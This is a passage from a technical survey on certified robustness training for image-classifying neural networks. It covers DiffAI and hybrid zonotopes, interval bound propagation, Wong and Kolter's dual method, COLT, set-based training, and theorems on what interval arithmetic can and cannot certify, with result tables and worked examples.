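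With hBox, the bounds themselves can jump. In the earlier example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), hBox bounds the difference by [−u, u] while l is slightly below 0. Once l reaches 0, hBox keeps the full affine forms and bounds the difference by exactly 0. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it. The zSwitch bounds don't jump at l = 0 or u = 0, but they can jump at −l = u, where zSwitch changes rules.

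### Mixing losses and raising ε

At the start of training, the bounds can be so loose that the loss gives no useful signal, as Singh and colleagues note. The usual remedy is a gradual recipe like that of IBP. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, added a small language to DiffAI for writing such recipes. Their version of the IBP recipe is

Mix(Point, Sub(Lin(0, 1, 150, 10), Box), Lin(0, 0.5, 150, 10)).

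Point is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, and Box is the abstract loss on a box. Sub shrinks that box to a fraction of its full size, and Mix takes a weighted average of the two losses. According to the software's documentation, Lin(0, 1, 150, 10) stays at 0 for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rises evenly to 1 over the next 150. The paper's text reverses the last two numbers, which would make the rise last only 10 epochs. On the documented schedule, the box has half its final radius at epoch 85 and its loss has a weight of 0.25. From epoch 160 on, the two losses have equal weight.

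Mirman and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that IBP had improved on DiffAI's results while training on the same domain, intervals. The two methods differed in the cross-entropy loss and the gradual schedule. Results from separate papers are therefore weak evidence about which domain trains better, unless the training recipes match.

The language can also combine abstract losses with attacks or place the boxes differently. In inclusion sampling, the program picks a random point in the perturbation set and draws a box around it that stays inside the set. During training, these boxes grow from single points to the full set. Some networks needed inclusion sampling. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, training with the plain recipe diverged and ended at 10.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. Inclusion sampling gave 28.5% standard and 20.5% certified accuracy.

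### Memory and batch size

Backpropagation makes zonotopes use much more memory. A verifier can discard a layer's generators once it has computed the next layer, but a training program has to keep them because the derivative of WG with respect to W involves G. For the CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig, the stored generators take about 770 megabytes per image before any unstable ReLU adds another. A batch of 50 images would take about 38 gigabytes, but the graphics cards used for the 2019 experiments had only 11 gigabytes. Boxes need about half a megabyte per image.

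The remaining options are smaller batches or fewer generators. Even a hybrid zonotope, which has only the 3,072 generators for the input, is too large for this network at that batch size. DeepPoly needs even more memory. Jovanović and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with DeepPoly, although DeepZ still fitted.

### Training with boxes, certifying with hybrid zonotopes

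DiffAI treats the training domain and the certifying domain as separate choices. The example command in the first release of *DiffAI* trains a network on MNIST with an ordinary loss and a box loss, then tests it with an attack and with zSwitch. Computing time alone justifies this division, because certification runs the analysis only once per image. Switching from boxes to hBox for certification is also safe, because hBox certifies every image that boxes certify.

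The first provable training methods handled networks with at most two convolutional layers. The 2018 DiffAI paper reported that its abstract transformers made it possible to train large networks with certified robustness. Singh and colleagues cite it for the finding that networks trained this way have stronger robustness guarantees than adversarially trained ones. By 2019, DiffAI, IBP and the successors of Wong and Kolter's method had scaled to networks of about 230,000 neurons.

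The 2019 paper gives results for a range of plain networks, using hBox for certification. Every training recipe it lists uses boxes to compute the abstract loss. Each cell below shows standard and certified accuracy in percent, and the neuron counts are for the CIFAR-10 versions.

| Network | Neurons | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 3/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
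| FFNN | 500 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 80.2 / 62.6 | 45.1 / 33.1 | 33.5 / 19.0 |
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 97.8 / 95.5 | 96.9 / 89.1 | 56.1 / 42.4 | 42.6 / 24.9 |
| ConvBig | 62,464 | 98.5 / 95.6 | 97.0 / 87.8 | 61.9 / 45.0 | 46.0 / 25.2 |
| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | 98.7 / 95.8 | 97.2 / 88.8 | 61.1 / 44.5 | 46.2 / 27.2 |

Using convolutional layers helps a lot, but making a convolutional network larger helps little. ConvLargeIBP has 47 times as many neurons as ConvSmall, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is only 2.3 points higher, and it does slightly worse on MNIST at 0.3. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 91.8% on MNIST at 0.3 and 31.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using only intervals for both training and certification, so a tighter certifier evidently could not make up for a weaker training recipe.

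### Abstract layers: changing precision within a network

The 2019 paper also made it possible to use a few generators where they might help most. It did this with abstract layers, which change the hybrid zonotope that passes through them but have no effect when the network runs on an ordinary input.

A correlation layer turns the private error terms of selected neurons into shared generators. The set of points stays the same, but later layers can now cancel errors. Suppose two neurons a and b each lie in [−1, 1], the next layer computes a + b and a − b, and the layer after that adds the two results. The sum is 2a, which lies in [−2, 2]. Private errors give bounds of [−4, 4], while shared generators give the exact bounds. A decorrelation layer instead removes generators and adds their absolute values to the private errors, which saves memory but loses precision.

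Mirman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-Tiny, a network with 312,000 neurons and shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. A configuration called FewCombo starts with 32 generators, cuts them to 8 after the first layer and 4 after the first block, and drops them all after the second. It adds 10 new ones before the final fully connected layers. These layers operate only during training, so the certifier was the same with and without them. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

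| Training recipe | Standard, without / with FewCombo | Certified, without / with FewCombo | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box schedule | 32.9 / 32.7 | 19.6 / 19.2 | 105 / 209 |
| Inclusion sampling | 33.6 / 30.0 | 19.3 / 20.3 | 106 / 205 |
| Inclusion sampling, growing region | 30.1 / 31.1 | 19.2 / 20.7 | 107 / 206 |
| The same, with an attack loss | 28.2 / 28.4 | 19.2 / 20.4 | 161 / 267 |

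Certified accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three of the four comparisons and fell by 0.4 points in the other, while training took up to twice as long. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so part of these differences may be due to chance. Still, this is an early case where somewhat tighter training bounds seem to have helped.

Adding more correlation did not help further. ManyFixed, which adds generators at more points in the network, reached 19.2% certified accuracy in a separate comparison, against 19.6% for FewCombo and 17.7% for the network without extra layers. Mirman and colleagues suspected that the cause was the order of ManyFixed's layers, which added generators and then immediately discarded some. On SkipNet-18 with abstract layers, certified accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.5% and standard accuracy rose by one point. That run also used half the batch size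 and an additional loss, so the extra precision may not have caused the drop.

### ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100

The paper's main aim was scale. In very deep networks, the bounds can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow before the program has computed any loss. For such cases Mirman and colleagues devised DeepLoss, which penalises overlap between the intervals of different neurons in a middle layer. These are their best certified results for each of the larger networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

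| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Seconds per epoch | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 233 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 66 million | 527 | 38.1 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 25 million | 176 | 35.1 | 19.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 748,000 | 727 | 36.4 | 21.9 |

These networks were larger than any earlier provably trained network, but none matched the much smaller ConvLargeIBP, which certified 27.2% at the same radius. Their training also made little use of zonotopes. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used boxes throughout, except for a correlation layer just before the last affine layer, which lets errors cancel in the logit differences. Mirman and colleagues also certified DenseNet-100 with boxes because it was so large. ResNet-Large did use abstract layers and two DeepLoss terms, but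 they stopped training it after 100 epochs because of the computation required.

The DiffAI paper suggests that shortcut connections make training easier because the network can first learn a small provable network that bypasses most layers, then bring in the others where they loosen the bounds only slightly. It does not test this directly.

### Wong and Kolter's dual method

Wong and Kolter reached the same ReLU bounds as DeepZ through linear programming. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in the same triangle that star sets use. Finding the smallest gap between the correct logit and a wrong one inside this enclosure is a linear program, but solving one for every image and class would take too long. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any feasible solution to the dual, optimal or not, gives a valid bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that this dual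 has the form of a network that runs backwards, much like backpropagation.

The dual network has one free number α between 0 and 1 at each unstable ReLU, the slope of the lower bounding line. α is set to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord and turns the triangle into the DeepZ band. The final bound is the value of the resulting linear function at x, minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its input coefficients, minus a penalty for each unstable ReLU where the bound uses the upper line. For o₀ − o₁ in the small network, this gives 0.717 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.117. The penalty is zero here because x₆ enters with a positive sign.

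The method also needs about as much computation as DeepZ. To get l and u for all the layers, it needs one pass for every input coordinate and another for every unstable ReLU, which equals the number of generators in DeepZ. The MNIST network, with two convolutional layers, took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one graphics card. Wong and Kolter say this is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. Some random initialisations failed to converge at ε = 0.1, but every one they observed converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs.

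Besides MNIST, they trained on three other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, at ε = 0.1, the error on unperturbed images rose from 9.36% with ordinary training to 21.73%, and the proof failed for 34.53% of images. On data from human activity sensors at ε = 0.05, the error on unperturbed inputs rose from 4.95% to 7.80%. PGD raised it to 21.52% and the proof failed for 21.90% of inputs, so the bound on the error under attack was almost exact. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, at ε = 0.01, PGD caused an error of about 34% and the proof failed for about 41% of images.

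After training, few ReLUs in any layer of the MNIST network were still unstable, which makes the bounds tighter and faster to compute. Many of the convolutional weights were also close to zero. Wong and Kolter attribute this sparsity to the term that multiplies ε by the absolute values of the coefficients.

They considered plain interval bounds too loose, based on a test of a random, untrained network with four hidden layers. At ε = 0.05, the network's first output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85. Their own bounds followed this range closely, while intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47]. They did not test a network trained on intervals, so the comparison could not show how much training would tighten the interval bounds.

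## Later zonotope training: attacks on hidden layers and penalties on set size

DiffAI and Wong and Kolter's method both compute a bound on the worst-case loss and differentiate it through every layer of the network. Two later methods keep the zonotopes but change the loss. COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) runs an attack inside the zonotope of a hidden layer. Set-based training computes an ordinary loss at the centre of the output zonotope and adds a penalty on the zonotope's size.

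### COLT: attacks inside a hidden layer

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) presents COLT, which combines adversarial training with a verifier. If a network is robust at x but a zonotope analysis fails to prove it, the zonotope at some hidden layer contains a point that no allowed input produces and that the remaining layers misclassify. Singh and colleagues call such a point a latent adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial training cannot find these points because it only tries actual inputs.

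COLT finds them by moving the attack into the network, one layer at a time:

1. Train the whole network with PGD on the images, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute a zonotope C₁ that encloses everything this layer can output for the perturbation set.
3. Search C₁ for the point with the highest loss, running the later layers exactly, and update the later layers to reduce that loss.
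4. Freeze the next layer, push the zonotope through it, and repeat.

Every layer that shapes the zonotope is frozen, so the gradient of the attack loss never passes through the DeepZ slopes. The later layers only have to classify a concrete point correctly, as in adversarial training. The drawback is that training can no longer adjust a frozen layer if its zonotope turns out to be too loose for a later stage.

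COLT therefore penalises looseness before it freezes a layer. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the objective for stage j as

κ(Lⱼ + ρⱼAⱼ₊₁) + (1 − κ)Lⱼ₋₁ + a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

Lⱼ is the loss at the worst point the attack finds in Cⱼ. Aⱼ₊₁ is the sum of −lu over the unstable ReLUs of the next layer, which is the total area of their DeepZ bands. The weight κ rises from 0 to 1 early in each stage, so training moves gradually from the old zonotope to the new one.

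The area penalty matters because the attack loss does not tighten the enclosure by itself. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which proposes a rival interval-based method, reports that strong latent adversarial examples were easy to find when the over-approximation was loose. It concludes that minimising the loss on them cannot guarantee a tighter enclosure.

The loss in COLT can be higher than the true worst-case loss, because enclosing the early layers adds unreachable points, or lower, because PGD may miss the worst point. If only the last affine layer remained to be trained and the search were perfect, the loss at the worst point for a given wrong class would match the DeepZ bound.

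### Projecting onto a zonotope

PGD has to project the result of each step back into the allowed region. Clipping each coordinate is enough for a box, but finding the nearest point in a zonotope requires solving a quadratic program, and doing that at every step for every image would take far too long.

The attack avoids this by searching over the noise variables e instead of moving the point directly, since every point in the zonotope has the form c + Ge. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to e is Gᵀ times the gradient with respect to the point. After each step, the attack clips every eᵢ to [−1, 1], which keeps c + Ge in the zonotope.

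In the small network of the previous sections, the zonotope's margin o₀ − o₁ is 1.008 − 0.05e₁ − 0.55e₂ + 0.292e₃. The attack lowers this margin by raising e₁ and e₂ and lowering e₃ until clipping stops them at (1, 1, −1). At that point x₆ is −0.042, which no input can produce, and the margin is 0.117, the DeepZ bound. COLT would train the last layer to increase the margin there.

The attack doesn't need the full generator matrix either. For a given e, the program can compute c + Ge in a single forward pass through the frozen layers, replacing each unstable ReLU by λx + μ + μe_new. Setting λ and μ requires l and u for every neuron, and those depend on the sums Σ|gᵢ|. COLT estimates these sums with Cauchy random projections. If each gᵢ is multiplied by an independent draw from the standard Cauchy distribution, the products add up to a Cauchy variable whose absolute value has median Σ|gᵢ|.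 A modest number of these random combinations can therefore replace thousands of generators. The estimates may be too small, so the regions used in training are not guaranteed to be sound, and certification has to use exact bounds.

### What COLT costs and what it achieved

Each stage of COLT is a separate training run, so a deeper network needs more runs. Balunovic and Vechev also used a different penalty weight ρⱼ and training radius at each stage, which De Palma and colleagues give as a reason the method is hard to use in practice. Singh and colleagues add that the zonotopes make COLT computationally demanding for larger models.

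On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev reported 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy with COLT. The best concurrent results were 71.5% and 54.0%. Five years later, Mao and colleagues trained a better-tuned interval (IBP) network that reached 67.49% and 55.99%, still below COLT on both measures.

The certified figure comes from a much stronger verifier than a zonotope pass. De Palma and colleagues describe training methods of this kind as designed for tight verification, which may encode part of the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for whether each unstable ReLU is active. The code released by SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020) requires Gurobi, a commercial solver, for certification, and according to its documentation, certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days. Networks trained directly on an upper bound typically gain little from a verifier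 tighter than the one used in training, according to De Palma and colleagues, whereas COLT's networks can benefit from one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, reran COLT and two interval-based methods with the same architecture, parameter settings and certification process. They also tested MAAR, their modification of COLT. Each cell shows standard and certified accuracy in percent.

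| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 58.0 / 47.8 | 47.8 / 24.9 | 98.8 / 95.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.6 / 48.6 | 48.5 / 26.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 |
| COLT | 80.0 / 58.6 | 51.3 / 26.7 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| MAAR | 77.7 / 62.8 | 47.6 / 29.8 | 99.1 / 97.3 |

COLT's advantage is large at 2/255 but small at 8/255, where it certifies 0.4 points more than CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, COLT also certifies less than the 32.0% that Gowal and colleagues reported for IBP with their slower verifier. Xu and colleagues left that result out because two other groups could not reproduce it.

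MAAR uses the same zonotopes as COLT and changes only the loss. It adds a term that keeps the output probabilities at the attacked point close to those at the original image, with more weight on images the network misclassifies. This raised certified accuracy at 2/255 by 4.2 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.3 points. Since changing the loss alone had this effect, COLT's lead over IBP may come as much from its attacks as from its zonotopes.

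De Palma and colleagues provide more direct evidence with IBP-R, a simpler alternative to COLT that uses no zonotopes in training. IBP-R attacks the input over a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be certified. It penalises −lu/2 for every unstable ReLU, as COLT does up to a constant, but it takes the bounds l and u from IBP and covers all layers at once. At 2/255 it averaged 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy, in less than a third of COLT's training time. At 8/255 it was competitive with COLT and took just over half the training time. IBP-R used a newer branch-and-bound verifier, so its 1.5-point lead over COLT in certified accuracy at 2/255 may not come from training. Even so, a network can evidently match COLT without zonotopes in training.

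### Set-based training: a penalty on size

Koller and colleagues instead wanted networks that a single zonotope pass could verify, since branch-and-bound had taken up to 34 hours on some MNIST networks in earlier work. Their method pushes a zonotope through the whole network and directly penalises the size of the resulting zonotope.

The volume of a zonotope is hard to compute, so they use the F-radius, a scaled Frobenius norm of the generator matrix. For an output zonotope Y with n outputs, centre c and generators G,

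‖Y‖_F = ‖G‖/n, where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G.

The set-based loss is

(1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖_F.

L is the ordinary cross-entropy at the centre, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The F-radius of the input box is proportional to ε, so dividing by ε makes the penalty measure how much the network enlarges the set.

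Koller and colleagues present this loss as a generalisation of the one in TRADES, an adversarial training method. TRADES trains with the ordinary loss plus a term that penalises the largest change in output an attack can find. The F-radius covers every direction in which the output can move, and it is computed from an enclosure that does not depend on an attack succeeding.

Unlike the robust cross-entropy loss, the set-based loss isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It also ignores which movements could change the prediction. In the small network, the two outputs are

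o₀ = 1.304 + 0.425e₁ + 0.175e₂ + 0.146e₃
o₁ = 0.296 + 0.475e₁ + 0.725e₂ − 0.146e₃.

The variable e₁ moves both logits by nearly the same amount, so it accounts for only 6% of the width of the margin's range. But it contributes 40% of the sum of squares in the F-radius, so much of the penalty would act on a movement that barely affects the margin.

### Gradients that form a zonotope

The loss depends on the centre and on every entry of G, so it has a derivative for each of them:

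c′ = (1 − τ) · ∇L(t, c) and G′ = τ/(εn‖G‖) · G.

Koller and colleagues treat this pair as a second zonotope, c′ + G′e, which they call the gradient set. Each output point c + Ge has the gradient c′ + G′e, with the same e. A descent step shifts every point equally in the direction that reduces the loss at the centre. Because G′ is a positive multiple of G, the step also pulls each point towards the centre in proportion to its distance.

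The gradient set passes backwards through the network much as an ordinary gradient does. An affine layer multiplies c′ and every column of G′ by Wᵀ. At a ReLU, the slope and height of the band depend on the incoming set, so the backward pass also includes their derivatives, as in DiffAI.

To update the weights, the program has to turn the gradient set into a single matrix. In ordinary training, a layer with input h and output gradient g has the weight gradient ghᵀ. For a layer whose input zonotope has centre c_in and generators G_in, the set-based version is

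gradient for W = c′c_inᵀ + G′G_inᵀ, and gradient for b = c′.

The first term is the ordinary update, computed at the centre. The second adds one product for each generator.

In the last layer of the small network, G equals WG_in, so the second term is proportional to WG_inG_inᵀ. Here G_inG_inᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.18 for x₅ and 0.053 for x₆. The update therefore shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, like weight decay in ordinary training, but it shrinks the weights on x₅ about 3.4 times as strongly because x₅ varies more.

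Koller and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, which they say use a single gradient and discard much of the information in the set. The methods differ more in their loss than in their arithmetic. Backpropagation in DiffAI also gives a derivative for every generator coefficient, but with one wrong class, these derivatives all come from the single setting of the noise variables that makes the margin smallest.

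### Keeping the number of generators down

Set-based training would have the same memory problem as DiffAI, so Koller and colleagues reduce the number of generators in two ways. They carry the errors from the activation layers forward as intervals and add them to the zonotope only at the end, much as hybrid zonotopes do. They also replace the input box with a zonotope built from a few attacks. If the k attacks find perturbations δ₁ to δ_k, the zonotope's centre is the image plus the average perturbation, and its generators are δ₁/k to δ_k/k.

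This input set runs from the original image through the average attack to a point twice as far out. It leaves out most of the perturbation set and can extend beyond it, so the training enclosure no longer covers exactly the inputs that the verifier checks. On MNIST with a 3-layer network, attack-based inputs gave 94.03% verified accuracy and the full box gave 93.83%, with almost identical standard accuracy.

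With these savings, an epoch on MNIST took 61 seconds, compared with 20 for IBP, 50 for TRADES and 6 for ordinary training. This overhead is far smaller than the two to three orders of magnitude that Wong and Kolter reported.

### Results with a single zonotope pass

Koller and colleagues report fast-verified accuracy, the share of test images that one zonotope pass proves robust without branch-and-bound. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on four datasets and reimplemented the competing methods. The figures are percentages averaged over the best three of five runs.

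| Dataset and ε | Method | Standard | Under PGD attack | Fast-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 97.76 | 96.32 | 95.58 ± 0.41 |
| | Set-based | 98.76 | 97.52 | 95.89 ± 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 46.54 | 42.13 | 36.83 ± 1.74 |
| | Set-based | 63.87 | 55.17 | 37.79 ± 1.55 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | IBP | 72.33 | 61.27 | 46.93 ± 3.09 |
| | Set-based | 82.66 | 72.35 | 39.60 ± 2.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 9.62 | 8.76 | 2.89 ± 1.27 |
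| | Set-based | 16.70 | 14.80 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

Set-based training has the higher standard accuracy on all four datasets, with a 17-point lead on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy is also higher than that of SABR, which trains on small boxes around attack points. TRADES has even higher standard accuracy, but a zonotope pass verified none of the images for TRADES-trained networks on any dataset.

The verified results are much less favourable to set-based training. Its leads over IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than the spread between runs. IBP is clearly ahead on SVHN, and on TinyImageNet the verifier proves robustness for almost no inputs to the set-based network. SABR has the highest average verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (39.96%) and TinyImageNet (3.68%).

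The IBP baseline is also weak. Gowal and colleagues certified about 44% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 using only intervals for training and certification, which is more than either method achieves here. Koller and colleagues point out that their own networks were smaller than most in the literature and that they averaged over runs instead of reporting the best one.

Verifying with zonotopes may favour set-based training, because that training shrinks much the same kind of shape that the verifier computes. DeepZ bounds are sometimes looser than interval bounds, so zonotope verification of an IBP-trained network might fail on images that intervals would certify. A fairer test would count an image as certified if either method proves it robust.

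A stronger verifier could also help the set-based networks more than the IBP networks. On CIFAR-10, the set-based networks' accuracy under attack is 17 points higher than their fast-verified accuracy, compared with 5 points for IBP. Many of the undecided images may be robust, and branch-and-bound could resolve some of them. The fast-verified figures show how these networks perform when verification has to be quick, but they can't establish which training method produces the more robust network.

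On MNIST, set-based training produced smaller output sets than IBP on average, but also slightly smaller verified radii. The average size of the output set, measured by its interval bounds, was 1.85 for set-based training, 4.77 for IBP and 276 for TRADES. The largest radius at which Koller and colleagues could verify an image averaged 0.178 for set-based training and 0.186 for IBP. Size alone is a poor guide to robustness because it depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by ten makes the output set ten times smaller without changing any prediction.

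### The effect of τ

The weight τ strongly affects the comparison with IBP. On CIFAR-10, Koller and colleagues varied it for a 3-layer network:

| τ | Standard accuracy (%) | Fast-verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.42 | 31.98 |
| 0.005 | 59.95 | 38.50 |
| 0.05 | 56.75 | 41.10 |
| 0.1 | 54.90 | 41.57 |
| 0.2 | 50.53 | 40.08 |
| 0.3 | 45.55 | 36.13 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used τ = 0.005, which favours standard accuracy. At τ = 0.2, even this smaller network beats the 6-layer IBP network on both measures. But IBP has a similar setting, and Koller and colleagues tested only one value of it.

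Verified accuracy is substantial even without the size penalty (τ = 0). On MNIST it was 89.40%, compared with 94.03% at the best setting. A likely reason is that the centre of the output zonotope differs from the network's output for the original image. Each unstable ReLU adds its offset μ to the centre, and with attack-based inputs the centre starts from the average attack. In the small network, the margin is 0.8 for the original input and 1.008 at the centre. The ordinary loss at the centre therefore depends on the bounds, and sometimes also on the attacks.

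### Changing the enclosure while keeping the loss

For the question of tightness, the most relevant experiment keeps the set-based loss and changes how the sets pass through the network. Koller and colleagues compared their own zonotope enclosure, the older one by Singh, Gehr and co-workers, and plain intervals, all on MNIST:

| Enclosure in training | Standard, 3 layers | Fast-verified, 3 layers | Fast-verified, 6 layers |
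|---|---|---|---|
| Koller's zonotope | 98.60 | 96.13 ± 0.13 | 97.08 ± 0.08 |
| Singh's zonotope | 98.36 | 94.44 ± 2.57 | 96.88 ± 0.19 |
| Intervals | 97.77 | 95.35 ± 0.27 | 95.96 ± 0.21 |

They attribute their enclosure's lead to its smaller approximation errors. But their proof that the errors are smaller covers only S-shaped functions such as tanh, and these networks use ReLU. For ReLU, their band is the same as the DeepZ band, so the first two rows should agree.

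Chance may explain the difference. The older enclosure's results vary widely on the 3-layer network, and its best run reached 96.04%, close to the new enclosure's best of 96.25%. Alternatively, the program may have applied the older rule for S-shaped functions to the ReLU. That rule would give an unstable ReLU a slope of 0, and the middle row would then describe zBox instead of DeepZ. Koller and colleagues don't specify which ReLU rule they used for that row.

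The gap between their zonotopes and intervals is more convincing. Zonotopes lead by 0.8 points on the smaller network and 1.1 on the larger, both more than the spread between runs, and they also improve standard accuracy on the smaller network. Training with the tighter enclosure seems to have produced a better network here, although the zonotope verifier may again have helped.

The F-radius complicates even this comparison. An interval puts all the variation of an output into one generator, while a zonotope spreads it over many, which gives a smaller F-radius for the same bounds. If 100 generators of equal length affect an output, the zonotope's F-radius is a tenth of the interval's. The same τ therefore penalises intervals much more heavily, and the interval networks might have done better with a smaller τ.

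Other training settings affected the results about as much as the choice of domain. In the main experiment, the 6-layer set-based network reached 95.89% on MNIST, 1.2 points below the zonotope result in this comparison and slightly below the interval result.

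## Theory: what tighter relaxations make possible

A trained network's accuracy depends on its loss, schedule and verifier as well as on the relaxation, so experiments are a poor way to judge the best a relaxation could do. Mathematical results avoid this problem because they concern which networks exist, whether or not training can find them. These results favour tighter relaxations, though by less than one might expect.

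### The best case for a tighter relaxation

Fix an architecture, a set of images and a radius ε. Write CR(θ, r) for the share of the images that relaxation r certifies when the network has weights θ. Suppose r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, meaning that its bounds are tighter on every network, so that it certifies every image r₂ certifies. Jovanović and colleagues prove that

max over θ of CR(θ, r₁) ≥ max over θ of CR(θ, r₂).

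Let θ₂ be the best weights for r₂. With these weights, the tighter relaxation r₁ certifies at least as many images as r₂. Under r₁, the best weights do at least as well as θ₂, because θ₂ is one of the candidates. An optimiser that always found the best weights would therefore never lose certified accuracy by switching to a strictly tighter relaxation.

Few pairs of relaxations meet the condition. hBox and IBP do, yet Jovanović and colleagues found that training with hBox gave lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. hBox certifies everything that IBP certifies on the IBP-trained network, so better weights for hBox existed, but training did not find them.

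DeepZ and IBP don't meet the condition, because IBP is tighter on a single ReLU. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary zonotope training. Computing both sets of bounds and keeping the tighter one for each output could restore the guarantee. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out a tie in certified accuracy, and it doesn't cover standard accuracy, which could be higher or lower at the optimum.

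### Intervals can certify an approximation of any continuous function

A tie is a real possibility. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0. They prove that some ReLU network approximates f so well that, for every box B in the set, the IBP output interval n(B) satisfies

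[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B.

This is possible because many networks compute the same function, and intervals are much tighter on some of them than on others. Consider a ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], IBP bounds the output of the left-hand network by [−1, 2] and that of the right-hand network by [0, 1], which is the exact range. The outer ReLU in the right-hand network removes the negative values that the intervals wrongly include.

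The general construction uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the range of f into slices of height δ/2 and builds one small network per slice, which outputs roughly 0 where f lies below the slice and 1 where f lies above it. Clipping keeps each output between 0 and 1, so a slice can add at most δ/2 of error, and only a few slices near l and u add any. Each slice network is a sum of flat-topped bumps placed on boxes of a fine grid.

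The number of bumps can be enormous. With ten cells per axis, each axis has 66 possible ranges of grid points, so MNIST, with 784 pixels, has 66⁷⁸⁴ possible boxes, or more than 10¹⁴²⁶. Baader and colleagues say that they prove a suitable network exists but offer no method for training one. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and shows that no efficient general construction exists for any abstract domain.

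For certified training, the theorem means that if a complete verifier can prove a network robust on some images, there is an equally accurate network that intervals alone can certify. If any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, their boxes don't overlap, so some continuous function classifies every box correctly, and a large enough network lets IBP certify 100% of the images. Both maxima in the theorem of Jovanović and colleagues are then 100%. On a finite set of such images, a tighter relaxation can have a higher optimum only if the network is too small for intervals to reach 100%.

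### What intervals cannot prove

The same three researchers later proved a limit on interval certification that sounds like the opposite result. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no ReLU network of any shape allows intervals to certify robustness around all three points at every radius below 1.

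The function 1 − |x| is robust in the required sense, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. As a network it is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the interval [−r, r], IBP bounds the output by [1 − 2r, 1], because it lets both ReLUs equal r at once. The proof for the middle point therefore works only for r below 1/2. A steeper network does better:

1 − (1/η) · ReLU(x − 1 + η) − (1/η) · ReLU(−x − 1 + η), with η between 0 and 1.

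Here both ReLUs stay at zero until |x| exceeds 1 − η, and IBP certifies the middle point at every radius below 1 − η/2. With η = 0.02, this limit is 0.99. For any given radius below 1, IBP can certify the middle point if the network is steep enough, but no single network works for all such radii.

The general proof starts from continuity, which forces the output to be 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives two inputs the same output v, some box strictly between them has v in its IBP interval. In the example, some box that touches neither −1 nor 1 therefore has 0 in its output interval, so IBP cannot prove the output is positive there.

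The two theorems are compatible because one allows an error of δ and the other allows none. As the radius approaches 1, the worst-case margin of a robust classifier shrinks to zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed δ.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limits are more severe. Suppose points on a line are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. Intervals cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points at radius α, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. The ReLUs' interval errors accumulate along the line, and no later layer clips them. Yet some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on such data at every radius below 1. According to Mirman and colleagues, two hidden layers are enough for universal approximation with intervals.

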